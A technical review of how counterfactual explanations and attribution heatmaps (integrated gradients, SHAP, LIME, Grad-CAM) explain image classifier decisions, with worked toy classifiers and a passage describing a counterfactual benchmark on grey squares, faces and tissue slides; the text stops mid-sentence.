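# Where counterfactual explanations of image classifiers fail, and what attribution methods add

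## What counterfactual and attribution explanations of image classifiers are

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as bird species or healthy and diseased tissue. The network learns its weights from labelled examples, and nobody writes down the rule it ends up with, so researchers have built methods for explaining single decisions after the fact. An attribution method scores each pixel or region by its contribution to the output, and people usually view the scores as a coloured heatmap over the picture. A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the picture, as close to the original as possible, that the classifier puts in a different class.

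*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a seabird photograph that a network labels "crested auklet". A heatmap marks the parts of the image that support this label, which might be the crown, the slender neck and the coloured beak. But a red-faced cormorant shares many of those parts, so the heatmap does not explain why the network did not answer "cormorant". A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to change for the network to give that answer. To find this change, Goyal and colleagues take a second photograph, which the network labels as a cormorant, and divide the network's internal representation of each photograph into a grid of cells. They try replacing each auklet cell with each cormorant cell, keep the replacement that raises the cormorant score most, and repeat until the network's decision changes. In this example the replacement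 is at the beak, so the network would call the auklet a cormorant if it had a beak like the cormorant's.

### The counterfactual search

Most later methods produce a whole new image instead of a patchwork of two. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the task as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') < 0 \;\text{ and }\; x' \in \mathcal{M}$$

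Here $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the candidate counterfactual. The classifier's output $f$ is positive for the class it assigned to the original and negative for the other class, so $f(x') < 0$ means the decision has changed. The distance $d$ measures how much $x'$ differs from $x$. Without it, any photograph of a cormorant would count as a solution, even though it would differ from the auklet in everything. A common choice is the sum of absolute pixel differences, which favours changing only a few pixels. $\mathcal{M}$ is the image manifold, the set of images that look like real members of the dataset. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, call the three requirements validity, closeness and realism.

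Programmers rarely solve this problem exactly. Instead, they turn the conditions into penalties, add them to the distance, and use gradient descent to change the image step by step. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) traces this approach to Wachter and colleagues in 2017.

The manifold condition might seem to be a matter of picture quality, but without it the search ends somewhere else entirely. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. For each of them the gradient gives the direction that pushes the decision towards the other class. Shift every number in its own direction by an amount too small to see, and 150,528 tiny pushes can add up to a changed decision. This is the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on classifiers:

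$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big)$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss on the original class and $\varepsilon$ the size of the shift. The result is an adversarial example: an image changed imperceptibly so that the classifier errs, without any meaningful change of content. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that such an image often satisfies both validity and closeness. It is also likely to lie nearer to the original than any picture with a redrawn beak, so a search that only minimises distance will tend to land on it. The two research fields have in fact been computing much the same thing. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes gradient-based attacks as finding the smallest perturbation that changes the output, and Wachter's method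 as finding the nearest counterfactual.

One option is to explain only adversarially robust classifiers, which are trained to resist such attacks. Their gradients produce visible, meaningful changes, but Augustin and colleagues object that robust networks are less accurate than the ones people want explained. The usual approach is to approximate the manifold with a generative model, a network that has learned to produce images like those in the dataset.

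An autoencoder is the simplest case. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers $z$, the latent vector, and its decoder $G$ rebuilds the image from $z$. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) runs the search on $z$ and leaves the pixels alone. In the notation above, each step is

$$z \leftarrow z - \eta \, \nabla_z f(G(z))$$

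with a small step size $\eta$, until the classifier's output reaches its target. Every candidate comes out of the decoder, so noise patterns that the decoder cannot draw are out of reach.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) draw sharper pictures. A generator learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. A plain GAN has no encoder, so the programmer must add one or search for the latent vector $z$ that reproduces a given photograph. A GAN trained on retinal photographs may also never learn to draw the signs of a particular disease, in which case changing $z$ cannot show that a classifier relies on them (*Explaining in Style*, 2021). StylEx, the system introduced in that paper, uses the classifier when training the GAN and penalises any reconstruction that the classifier scores differently from the original.

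Diffusion models, which *FiRe* (2026) describes as a major direction in the field, learn to remove noise from images gradually. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes the usual method, which adds noise to the original photograph and then denoises it while the classifier's gradient steers each step towards the target class. Augustin and colleagues start halfway through a 200-step process to preserve enough of the original. Two other diffusion methods, DiME and ACE, recur in the benchmarks. DiME is slow because it repeatedly cleans up images to compute the gradients that guide the denoising. ACE begins with an adversarial attack and filters it through the diffusion model, so that the remaining changes look more like image content.

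None of this guarantees the manifold condition. When Augustin and colleagues guided the diffusion with a non-robust classifier, the images hardly changed and resembled adversarial examples. They fixed this by taking the gradient of a second, robust classifier and adjusting it to lie within 30 degrees of the gradient of the classifier under study. That works visually, but *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* found that the second classifier then confounds the explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) shows searches getting stuck in adversarial regions on the manifold itself. Bender and colleagues explain that this can happen because a classifier's score has small accidental dips even among realistic images, and a search for the nearest changed decision will find them, as it does in their benchmarks of grey squares, altered faces and tissue slides.

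### The attribution families

Attribution needs no new picture, and most methods are a few lines of code. They differ in what they take "contribution" to mean.

The oldest attribution method uses the gradient. For each pixel $x_i$, it computes $\partial F / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the class score $F$ would change if that pixel changed slightly. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* notes that the resulting maps do not separate pixels that support a class from pixels that count against it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate a deeper objection with a one-input network whose score rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though $x$ has produced the whole score.

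Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the image with a baseline $\bar{x}$, a reference image that should carry no evidence, often a black one:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In effect, the method fades the picture in from black, averages the gradient at each pixel along the way, and multiplies that average by the change in the pixel's value. In the one-input example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct score of 1. The scores of all pixels always add up to $F(x) - F(\bar{x})$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Approximating the integral takes between 20 and 300 evaluations of the network.

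Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backward through the network, layer by layer. At each layer, it divides each unit's portion of the score among the units that feed into it, until the score has been distributed over the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can produce different maps for two networks that compute the same function but have different internal wiring.

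Grad-CAM computes gradients only back to the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of coarse feature maps. It weights each map by the average gradient of the score with respect to that map, sums the weighted maps, and enlarges the result to the size of the image to produce a heatmap. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, caution that the enlargement can make heatmaps too smooth.

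LIME uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It cuts the image into patches of similar colour, hides random subsets of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which patches are visible. The model's coefficients are the attribution. Re Depaolini and Hasson used up to 150 patches and 1,200 partly hidden copies per image. Their linear models explained roughly 43 to 60 per cent of the variation in the networks' outputs, so the explanations left out much of what the networks did.

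SHAP uses Shapley values from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one by one. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! such orders, so implementations approximate them. Shapley values can disagree with integrated gradients even when both are computed exactly. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients credit $x_1$ with the whole output, while Shapley values credit each input with half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

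### Known weaknesses of heatmaps

A heatmap can highlight a region but does not show what about that region matters. In StylEx's example, a classifier of lions and cheetahs responds to eye size, but a heatmap can at best highlight the eyes. *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about electrocardiograms, where a highlighted T-wave (the bump that follows each heartbeat) could mean that the wave's height, shape or timing matters.

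The choice of baseline also affects the attributions. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - \bar{x}_i$ is zero for every black pixel. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the pixels of a black camera therefore get no attribution, even if the network relies on them heavily. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) adds that an all-black image is unlike anything in most networks' training data, and mentions random noise as an alternative. Bender and colleagues suggest using a counterfactual as the baseline. Discriminative attribution does something similar for synapses in the fly brain.

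Attribution heatmaps can also change when a network is retrained. Arends and colleagues trained 90 networks, ten for each of nine heart diagnoses, varying only the random starting weights within each ten. The mean area under the ROC curve (AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. But across 12 attribution methods, heatmaps of the same recording from networks with different starting weights had an average correlation of only 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The average ranged from 0.29 for Guided Grad-CAM to 0.82 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad's higher correlation is not clearly an advantage, because its maps still somewhat resembled the originals after the researchers randomised the network's weights. The data were voltage traces over time, not photographs, so these numbers may not carry over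 to images.

The evidence from images is more mixed. Re Depaolini and Hasson trained networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures, and their Grad-CAM maps correlated between seeds at 0.78 to 0.99. But they retrained only the last few layers on top of a frozen network, which greatly limits how much the maps can differ. Agreement between different architectures was weak, and with a pixel-masking method it was mostly near zero. In *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of lung CT scans, networks whose predictions agreed at a rate above 0.99 had LIME maps that overlapped by less than 0.26. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured how far heatmaps of chest X-rays moved during fine-tuning. InceptionV3 looked most stable under LayerCAM (an overlap of 0.777, against 0.699 for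 DenseNet201), but DenseNet201 looked most stable under Grad-CAM++ (0.690 against 0.643).

Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences between the networks, since two networks can reach the same score from different evidence. Either way, a heatmap from one network is poor grounds for a claim about the disease or about what any other network would use.

### Four kinds of cue

How well a counterfactual or attribution explanation works should depend on what the evidence looks like in the image. This report describes that evidence with four terms, which can overlap because they refer to different properties of a cue: how far it spreads, how visible it is, and whether it belongs to the task.

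A localised cue, like the auklet's beak, sits in a small, separable part of the image. Both approaches should handle it with little difficulty, because a heatmap can mark that part and a counterfactual can redraw it without changing the rest.

A distributed cue, such as stain colour, brightness or texture, spreads over much or all of the image. *AgroVisNet* (2026) gives an example using photographs of diseased radish, potato and gourd leaves. It deleted the pixels that two versions of Grad-CAM ranked highest and plotted the classifier's confidence, so a smaller area under the curve means a faster drop. The areas were 0.356 and 0.340, compared with 0.225 for deleting pixels at random, so the heatmaps did worse than chance. The leaf fills the frame, and deleting one compact patch leaves most of the diseased texture in place. A test that adds pixels back in did favour the heatmaps. Heatmaps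 should therefore be poor at explaining distributed cues, since at best they highlight the whole leaf without showing that texture is the cue. A counterfactual can in principle show a change of colour or texture, but the distance $d$ increases with every altered pixel, which steers the search towards some smaller change elsewhere.

A subtle cue is one that the classifier can use but a person can barely see or cannot name, such as the fine detail in a retinal photograph that indicates diabetic swelling. Such cues should be the hardest for counterfactuals to show. The generator may leave the detail out, and even if it draws the detail correctly, the viewer may see two identical pictures and be unable to rule out an adversarial example. A heatmap can still mark the cue's location if the attribution method detects it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly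 Attribute Features?*, tested this by randomising the labels of bird photographs and then planting a blur, a brightness change, a hue shift, pixel noise or a watermark in one class only. A network that scored above 95 per cent had to be using the planted cue. SHAP did best of the five methods tested, but on average it put only 69 per cent of its attribution inside the altered regions, which covered 40 per cent of the image. No method was dependable on the fainter cues.

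A spurious cue is correlated with the label in the training data but irrelevant to the task. The standard example is a photographer's watermark that appeared mostly on pictures of horses. LRP maps highlighted the watermark, and researchers concluded that the network relied on it. They call such a network a Clever Hans classifier, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner for cues.

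Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, have since cast doubt on that inference. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs: one with a watermark on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, one with it on half of each, and one without it. The first group of networks learned to rely on the watermark, and their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it stopped predicting the class. Yet all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups, including the networks trained without it. The watermark's presence in the test image explained over 45 per cent of the variation in its relative importance, while its association with a class in training explained at most 3 per cent. Clark and colleagues discarded the sign of the scores, so the result concerns how strongly the methods highlight the watermark, not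 which class it counts towards.

Heatmaps should therefore produce false alarms when spurious cues are conspicuous. A counterfactual can test directly whether the classifier relies on such a cue, because if removing only the watermark changes the decision, the decision must have depended on it. But the search has to find that edit. If it stops at the first small change to the animal's face that changes the decision, it will leave the watermark in place.

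## Small worked classifiers: what each kind of explanation leaves out

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a real network's decision, so when a heatmap and a counterfactual disagree, it is hard to tell which is wrong. With a classifier that has only a handful of inputs, anyone can read the rule and work out each explanation by hand. The classifiers below are illustrations of this kind and were not trained on images.

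### A strong feature and a weak one

The first rule comes from Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*. It has two features, $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 1, and its decision is positive when

$$0.45a + 0.1b \ge 0.5$$

At $a = b = 1$ the sum is 0.55, which is 0.05 above the threshold, so the decision is positive. Setting $a$ to zero leaves 0.1, and setting $b$ to zero leaves 0.45. Either change flips the decision, although the weight of $a$ is 4.5 times that of $b$.

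Smaller changes work too. Lowering $a$ alone by just over 0.11 is enough, as is lowering $b$ alone by just over 0.5. Which counterfactual is "closest" depends on the distance the programmer chose. A search that minimises the total change lowers only $a$. If the distance is the number of changed features, lowering $a$ alone and lowering $b$ alone are equally close. A search that minimises Euclidean distance lowers both, $a$ by about 0.106 and $b$ by about 0.024.

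Mothilal and colleagues scored the two features with LIME, SHAP and two counterfactual methods. A counterfactual doesn't include feature scores, so they generated several and used how often each feature changed as its score. One counterfactual method reruns Wachter's search from random starting points. The other, DiCE, searches for several counterfactuals at once and favors ones that differ from each other.

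| Method | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, median input as baseline | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| SHAP, training data as baseline | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| DiCE, share of counterfactuals that change the feature | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| Wachter's search, same share | 1.0 | 0.975 |

LIME comes close to the ratio of the weights. The counterfactual methods rate the features almost equally, partly because the count ignores the size of a change, so a cut of 0.02 counts as much as a cut of 0.5.

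The two SHAP rows differ, even though the method, rule and input are the same, because they use different baselines. One baseline is the median input, roughly $(0.5, 0.5)$. From there, raising $a$ to 1 brings the sum to 0.5, just enough for a positive classification, while raising $b$ to 1 brings it only to 0.325, so SHAP gives $a$ all the credit. With the training data as baseline, SHAP averages over inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Fixing $a$ at 1 makes half of them positive, fixing $b$ at 1 makes one in nine positive, and fixing neither makes one in 36 positive. Putting these fractions into the Shapley formula gives 0.68 for $a$ and 0.29 for $b$, which matches the table up to sampling error.

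A third baseline, $(0, 0)$, gives different scores from the first two. Each feature gets one half because neither is enough without the other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that the most consequential choice in Shapley attribution is often how to fill in absent features, and here that choice changes the score of $b$ from zero to one half.

### When both cues must be present, and when either will do

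Now suppose a network uses only two features of a bird photograph, a red beak and a white wing bar. Each is either present (1) or absent (0), and the photograph shows both. The baseline is a bird with neither.

In the second example, the network names the species only if it detects both cues, the beak and the wing bar. The closest counterfactual removes only one of them, because that is enough to change the decision. If the beak covers fewer pixels than the wing bar, the search repaints the beak. A viewer learns that the beak matters but has no reason to suspect that the wing bar does too. Rerunning the search may not help, since repainting the beak will always be the smaller edit.

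Shapley values do include the wing bar. If the beak is revealed first, the score stays at 0. Revealing the wing bar then raises it to 1, so the wing bar gets the credit. In the other order, the beak gets the credit. Averaging over both orders gives each cue a Shapley value of one half.

In the third example, either cue is enough for the network to predict the class. Removing only the beak does not change the output because the wing bar is still there, so the counterfactual has to remove both. Deleting one region at a time, which is a simple attribution method, gives both cues a score of zero, as if the network used neither. The Shapley values are again one half each, because the cue added first gets all the credit and each cue comes first in half of the orders.

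| | Both cues required | Either cue enough |
|---|---|---|
| Closest counterfactual removes | one cue | both cues |
| Drop in score when one cue is deleted | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Integrated gradients | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| LIME coefficients | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

Integrated gradients requires smooth versions of the two rules, $ab$ and $a + b - ab$. The LIME row assumes a plain linear fit to the four possible pictures. The two fits differ in their constant terms, $-\tfrac14$ and $+\tfrac14$, which a heatmap does not show.

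Three standard attribution methods give identical heatmaps for two networks that work quite differently, while the networks' counterfactuals differ. One-at-a-time deletion also distinguishes the networks, but only because its map for the second is blank.

The counterfactual's advantage depends on the edit making no unnecessary changes. Suppose red beaks and white wing bars nearly always occur together in the training photographs. An image generator may then remove both even when removing one would change the decision, and the network that requires both cues will look like the one that accepts either. To check, a researcher can put each cue back separately and see whether the original decision returns.

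### Necessity and sufficiency

These cases differ in whether a cue is necessary or sufficient. Mothilal and colleagues define both as probabilities. A feature's necessity is the share of situations with the original decision in which changing that feature alone would flip it. Its sufficiency is how often the decision stays the same when the feature keeps its value and everything else varies.

Suppose half of all birds have the wing bar. For the network that requires both cues, the red beak has a necessity of 1, because the network never predicts the species without it, and a sufficiency of ½, because adding it produces that prediction only for birds that also have the wing bar. For the network that accepts either cue, the red beak has a necessity of ½ and a sufficiency of 1.

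According to Mothilal and colleagues, counterfactual methods look for necessary features, while LIME and SHAP tend towards sufficient ones. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) makes the claim about SHAP precise. SHAP assigns each subset of features a value, which is the expected output when those features keep their values and the rest come from the baseline. For a yes-or-no classifier, this is the probability that the subset is sufficient. A Shapley value is therefore the average amount by which adding a feature to a random subset increases that probability.

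Shapley values can't distinguish the two bird networks because they average each cue's contribution over all the orders in which the cues can be revealed. The beak adds nothing when revealed first and everything when revealed second if the network requires both cues, and the reverse if either cue is enough. Hiding the cues in the opposite order, instead of revealing them, turns one rule into the other. Averaging over all orders therefore mixes necessity with sufficiency, and calling Shapley values a measure of sufficiency alone is too generous.

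Mothilal and colleagues also tested how necessary and sufficient the top-ranked features are in practice, using tabular income and credit data with 200 test cases per dataset. One credit dataset had 20 features. When a search could change only one of the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest, the flip rate (the share of attempted counterfactuals that change the decision) never passed 50 per cent and was often below 30. Changing the other 17 features flipped the decision almost every time. Holding a top-ranked feature fixed hardly reduced the flip rate, so those features were not sufficient either.

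The comparison is uneven because a search over 17 features can try many more changes than a search over one. The ranking was still informative, since changing higher-ranked features generally flipped more decisions. But on a hospital dataset with 222 features, changing LIME's third-ranked feature flipped almost twice as many decisions as changing its first or second. All of these tests used tabular data, and the rates for image regions could be quite different.

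### What a single edit misses

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that counterfactual tests systematically miss causes when several are present and each is sufficient on its own. The paper is about components inside networks, which researchers often study by switching off one at a time and watching the output. In its example, taken from philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. The bottle would still have shattered if either rock had been missing, so the test implies that neither rock broke it. Engineers can remove large parts of trained networks with little loss of performance, which suggests that such redundancy is common.

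In a worse version, the second component takes over only after the first is gone, so the test detects the first component but not its backup.

This weakens the watermark test for Clever Hans classifiers. If removing the watermark doesn't change the decision, either the watermark or the horse may still be enough on its own to produce it. The network would then classify an empty field with a watermark as a horse. A counterfactual search that can edit the whole picture could in principle remove both cues, but a search confined to one region will fail.

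Mueller suggests testing combinations of components, and inserting a cause where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present. Insertion distinguishes the two bird networks, because painting a red beak on a plain bird changes the output of the network that accepts either cue but not the output of the one that requires both.

Another remedy is to collect every minimal edit instead of only the nearest one. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) prove that minimal sufficient sets and minimal flipping sets of features determine each other. A sufficient set guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take, and a flipping set is a group of features whose change can flip the decision. Either set is minimal if removing any feature would make it lose that property. Every minimal sufficient set shares at least one feature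 with every minimal flipping set.

A rule from Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, shows how this works. It has six yes-or-no features, all equal to 1, and is positive when

$$x_1 \text{ and } \big(x_2 \text{ or } (x_3 \text{ and } x_4)\big)$$

The minimal flipping sets are $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_2, x_3\}$ and $\{x_2, x_4\}$. Choosing at least one feature from each, with no feature that could be dropped, gives the minimal sufficient sets, $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_1, x_3, x_4\}$. The nearest counterfactual would change only $x_1$ and give no information about $x_2$, $x_3$ or $x_4$, but the full list of minimal edits covers all four. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states the general result that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some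 minimal flipping set. So we can get the information about the wing bar from counterfactuals if we generate enough of them. DiCE encourages this by rewarding diversity, but it doesn't guarantee a complete list.

Albini and colleagues use the same rule to show what attribution can add to a counterfactual that changes more than it needs to. Their counterfactual sets the first five features to 0, including $x_5$, which the rule ignores. Counting changed features gives each of the five a score of $\tfrac15$. Shapley values with the counterfactual as baseline give $\tfrac{7}{12}$, $\tfrac{3}{12}$, $\tfrac{1}{12}$, $\tfrac{1}{12}$ and 0. The highest value belongs to the necessary feature, the next three to partial contributors, and the 0 to $x_5$. In an image, $x_5$ might be a patch of background that the generator redrew along with the beak.

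Using the counterfactual as the baseline for attribution still doesn't show whether the features it left unchanged matter. For the network that requires both cues, if the baseline is the edited photograph with only the beak removed, the beak scores 1 and the wing bar scores 0, because the wing bar is the same in both pictures. More generally, Albini and colleagues prove that when every change in a counterfactual is necessary, Shapley values based on the yes-or-no decision divide the credit equally among the changed features, so they add no information beyond the edit itself.

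Shapley values also don't reliably filter out irrelevant features under at least one definition of absence. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any set of four or more yes-or-no features, there are rules under which an irrelevant feature has a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one.

### A cue spread over every pixel

The last example is a distributed cue. Let the classifier's score be a weighted sum of pixel values, with weights $w$, and suppose the score must fall by $m$ for the decision to change. An edit $r$ adds $w \cdot r$ to the score, so the search has to solve

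$$\min_r \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot r = -m$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|w \cdot r|$ is at most $\|w\|\,\|r\|$, so no edit shorter than $m / \|w\|$ can work. An edit reaches this minimum only if it points in the direction exactly opposite to $w$, which gives

$$r = -\frac{m}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

Each pixel changes by $m$ times its own weight, divided by $\|w\|^2$.

Suppose $m = 1$ and pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With 100 pixels of weight 0.1, $\|w\|^2$ is 1 and every pixel darkens by 0.1, or about 25 of 255 grey levels, which most people would see. With 10,000 pixels of weight 0.01, $\|w\|^2$ is again 1, but every pixel darkens by only 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels, which is invisible. Both edits have a Euclidean length of 1, so they are equally large by the distance used in the search.

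The invisible edit is a correct explanation, because the classifier responds to overall brightness and the edit lowers it. It is also, in practice, an adversarial example, because the viewer sees two pictures that look identical but have different labels. Restricting the search to the image manifold does not help, because a photograph that is one per cent darker is just as realistic as the original.

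Switching to the sum of absolute differences does not solve the problem either. For the larger image, the sum is 100 whether the search darkens all 10,000 pixels by 0.01 or turns 100 white pixels black. The second edit is visible, but it looks like scattered specks and does not show that brightness is the cue. Exaggerating the first edit tenfold would make the darkening clear, but the result would no longer be the closest counterfactual.

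*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies the same formula to deep networks by treating the network as linear around the current image, taking a step, and repeating until the decision changes. The average edit was 0.19 per cent of the length of the image for GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet photographs, and 20 per cent for a small network that reads handwritten digits. These networks differ in several ways besides image size, but very small edits are clearly not limited to the linear example.

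Attribution methods also have trouble with this cue. With a black baseline, integrated gradients and SHAP both score each pixel as its weight times its value. On an evenly grey image with pixel values of 0.5, each of the 10,000 pixels scores 0.005, so the heatmap is all one colour.

But these scores add up to the output, so a researcher can sum them by region. Each half of the picture contributes 25 of the total 50. If the classifier used only the left half, the sums would be 25 and 0. On a real heatmap, noise can hide such small contributions at single pixels, but summing over thousands of pixels should average much of the noise away. The sums show how much each region contributes, but they still don't show that the evidence is brightness. Summing also requires additive scores, which plain gradients and Grad-CAM don't provide.

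### Where trained networks differ

Researchers studying real networks have to hide patches of the image, because they have no list of cues to switch on and off. The results do not clearly match either bird network.

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, divided 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches each and blurred different combinations to find minimal sets of visible patches that kept at least 90 per cent of the network's original confidence. ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, had an average of 6.8 such sets per photograph, with about seven patches in each. These sets can share most of their patches, so their number doesn't show how many separate cues the network accepts. In *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), when sets could share at most one patch,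 about 30 per cent of 5,000 images had more than one sufficient set. This is the better estimate of how often a network, like the one that accepts either cue, can reach the same answer from separate parts of the image.

Jiang and colleagues then removed patches from the sufficient sets. An average of 297 of the reduced sets kept at least half of the original confidence in ResNet50, compared with 7,268 in Swin-T, a transformer of similar size and accuracy. Evidence in Swin-T seems to accumulate gradually, so losing one patch usually lowers the confidence only a little. The count can also depend on how a network rescales its internal signals. In one network, replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation cut the count from 3,090 to 673.

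Deleting components one at a time is less misleading than the bird example implies. Mueller concedes that when several components contribute to an effect, their contributions usually add up gradually, so each has a measurable effect of its own. He also notes that nobody had yet demonstrated the Suzy-and-Billy pattern in large language models.

Sufficiency is also less stable in trained networks than in the bird examples, where a sufficient cue stays sufficient whatever else the picture contains. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, blacked out all but a small set of pixels in a photograph of a ladybird, and ResNet50 still classified it correctly. Restoring a few more pixels changed the answer to a newt, and restoring the whole photograph changed it back. Such a set is sufficient only against a black background, whereas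 the theorem of Ignatiev and colleagues requires sets that remain sufficient whatever the other pixels are. Kelly and Chockler prove that finding exact sets of either kind is computationally intractable in general, so researchers have to approximate them for photographs.

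## Grey squares, altered faces and tissue slides: where the search for counterfactuals fails

For a rule with six yes-or-no inputs, anyone can find the nearest counterfactual by trying the combinations. For a photograph, a program has to search, usually by following gradients, and it may find nothing, or an edit that doesn't explain the decision. In a 2025 benchmark by Bender and colleagues, one method changed the classifier's decision on 99 per cent of face photographs when the task was to recognise a smile, but on only 3.4 per cent of synthetic pictures of a grey square.

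### Five sets of images

The tasks differ mainly in how much of the image the cue covers. Two use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. One network recognises smiles, a localised cue around the mouth, and another recognises blond hair, which covers many more pixels.

For the third task, Bender and colleagues added a small copyright tag to the bottom right corner of the smile photographs, so that the tag's presence correlated with smiling. The tag is a localised, spurious cue that is easy to learn because its appearance and position vary little. They trained a ResNet18 (a small convolutional network) and a vision transformer on these pictures. The other tasks used only ResNet18.

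The fourth set is synthetic. Each picture shows a small square on a plain background, and four numbers describe it completely: the brightness of the square, the brightness of the background, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. The task is to decide whether the square's brightness is above 0.5. In the training pictures, the background's brightness tends to be on the same side of 0.5 as the square's. Since the background covers more pixels and never moves, the network learns to rely on its brightness, a spurious cue distributed across the picture.

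The fifth set comes from Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of stained tissue. Bender and colleagues selected patches so that every malignant one came from one hospital and every benign one from another. Hospitals stain their slides differently, so a network can separate the classes by stain colour, a distributed cue, without learning what a tumour looks like.

### DiME, FastDiME and ACE

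The benchmark compares three existing methods with the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which Bender and colleagues designed. All four use a diffusion model to keep the edits realistic.

*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduced DiME. A classifier trained on clean pictures gives poor gradients on noisy ones, so at every step of the guided denoising, DiME runs a second, complete denoising and takes the gradient on the clean result. This takes about 1,800 steps per counterfactual, according to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*. To keep the result near the original, DiME also penalises the sum of absolute pixel differences and a perceptual distance, which compares the two pictures' features inside another network. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng,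 Pegios and colleagues, 2023) introduced FastDiME, which replaces the second denoising with a quick estimate of the clean picture.

ACE, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) presented in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, filters an adversarial attack through the diffusion model. As Ha and Bender (2025) describe in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, ACE adds noise to the altered picture up to a chosen depth, then removes it before the classifier receives the picture. This wipes out most fine-grained patterns. A procedure called RePaint then restores the original pixels wherever the edit changed little, and the diffusion model smooths the joins.

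### How the benchmark scores an edit

The flip rate counts every attempt, but most of the other measures count only successful ones, so a method can score well on them by succeeding on just a few easy pictures.

The non-adversarial rate is meant to detect counterfactuals that flip a network's prediction by exploiting quirks of its particular weights. Bender and colleagues train a second network, starting from different random weights, to reproduce the first network's outputs. The rate is the share of successful counterfactuals that also flip the second network's prediction.

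The dominant rate concerns the choice of cue. In the square pictures the network relies mostly on the background, so most counterfactuals should change the background. The measure is

$$\text{dominant rate} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}}}{R_{\text{true}}}$$

where $R_{\text{true}}$ is how often the dominant feature outweighs its competitor in the classifier's decisions and $R_{\text{actual}}$ is how often the counterfactual changes that feature. A score near 100 per cent is best.

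Sparsity and diversity need a list of meaningful features. For faces this is the 40 attribute scores of a separate network, for squares the four numbers, and for tissue the tumour and hospital scores of a network trained on the full dataset, where the two do not coincide. If $\Delta$ is the change in these features between the original and the counterfactual, then

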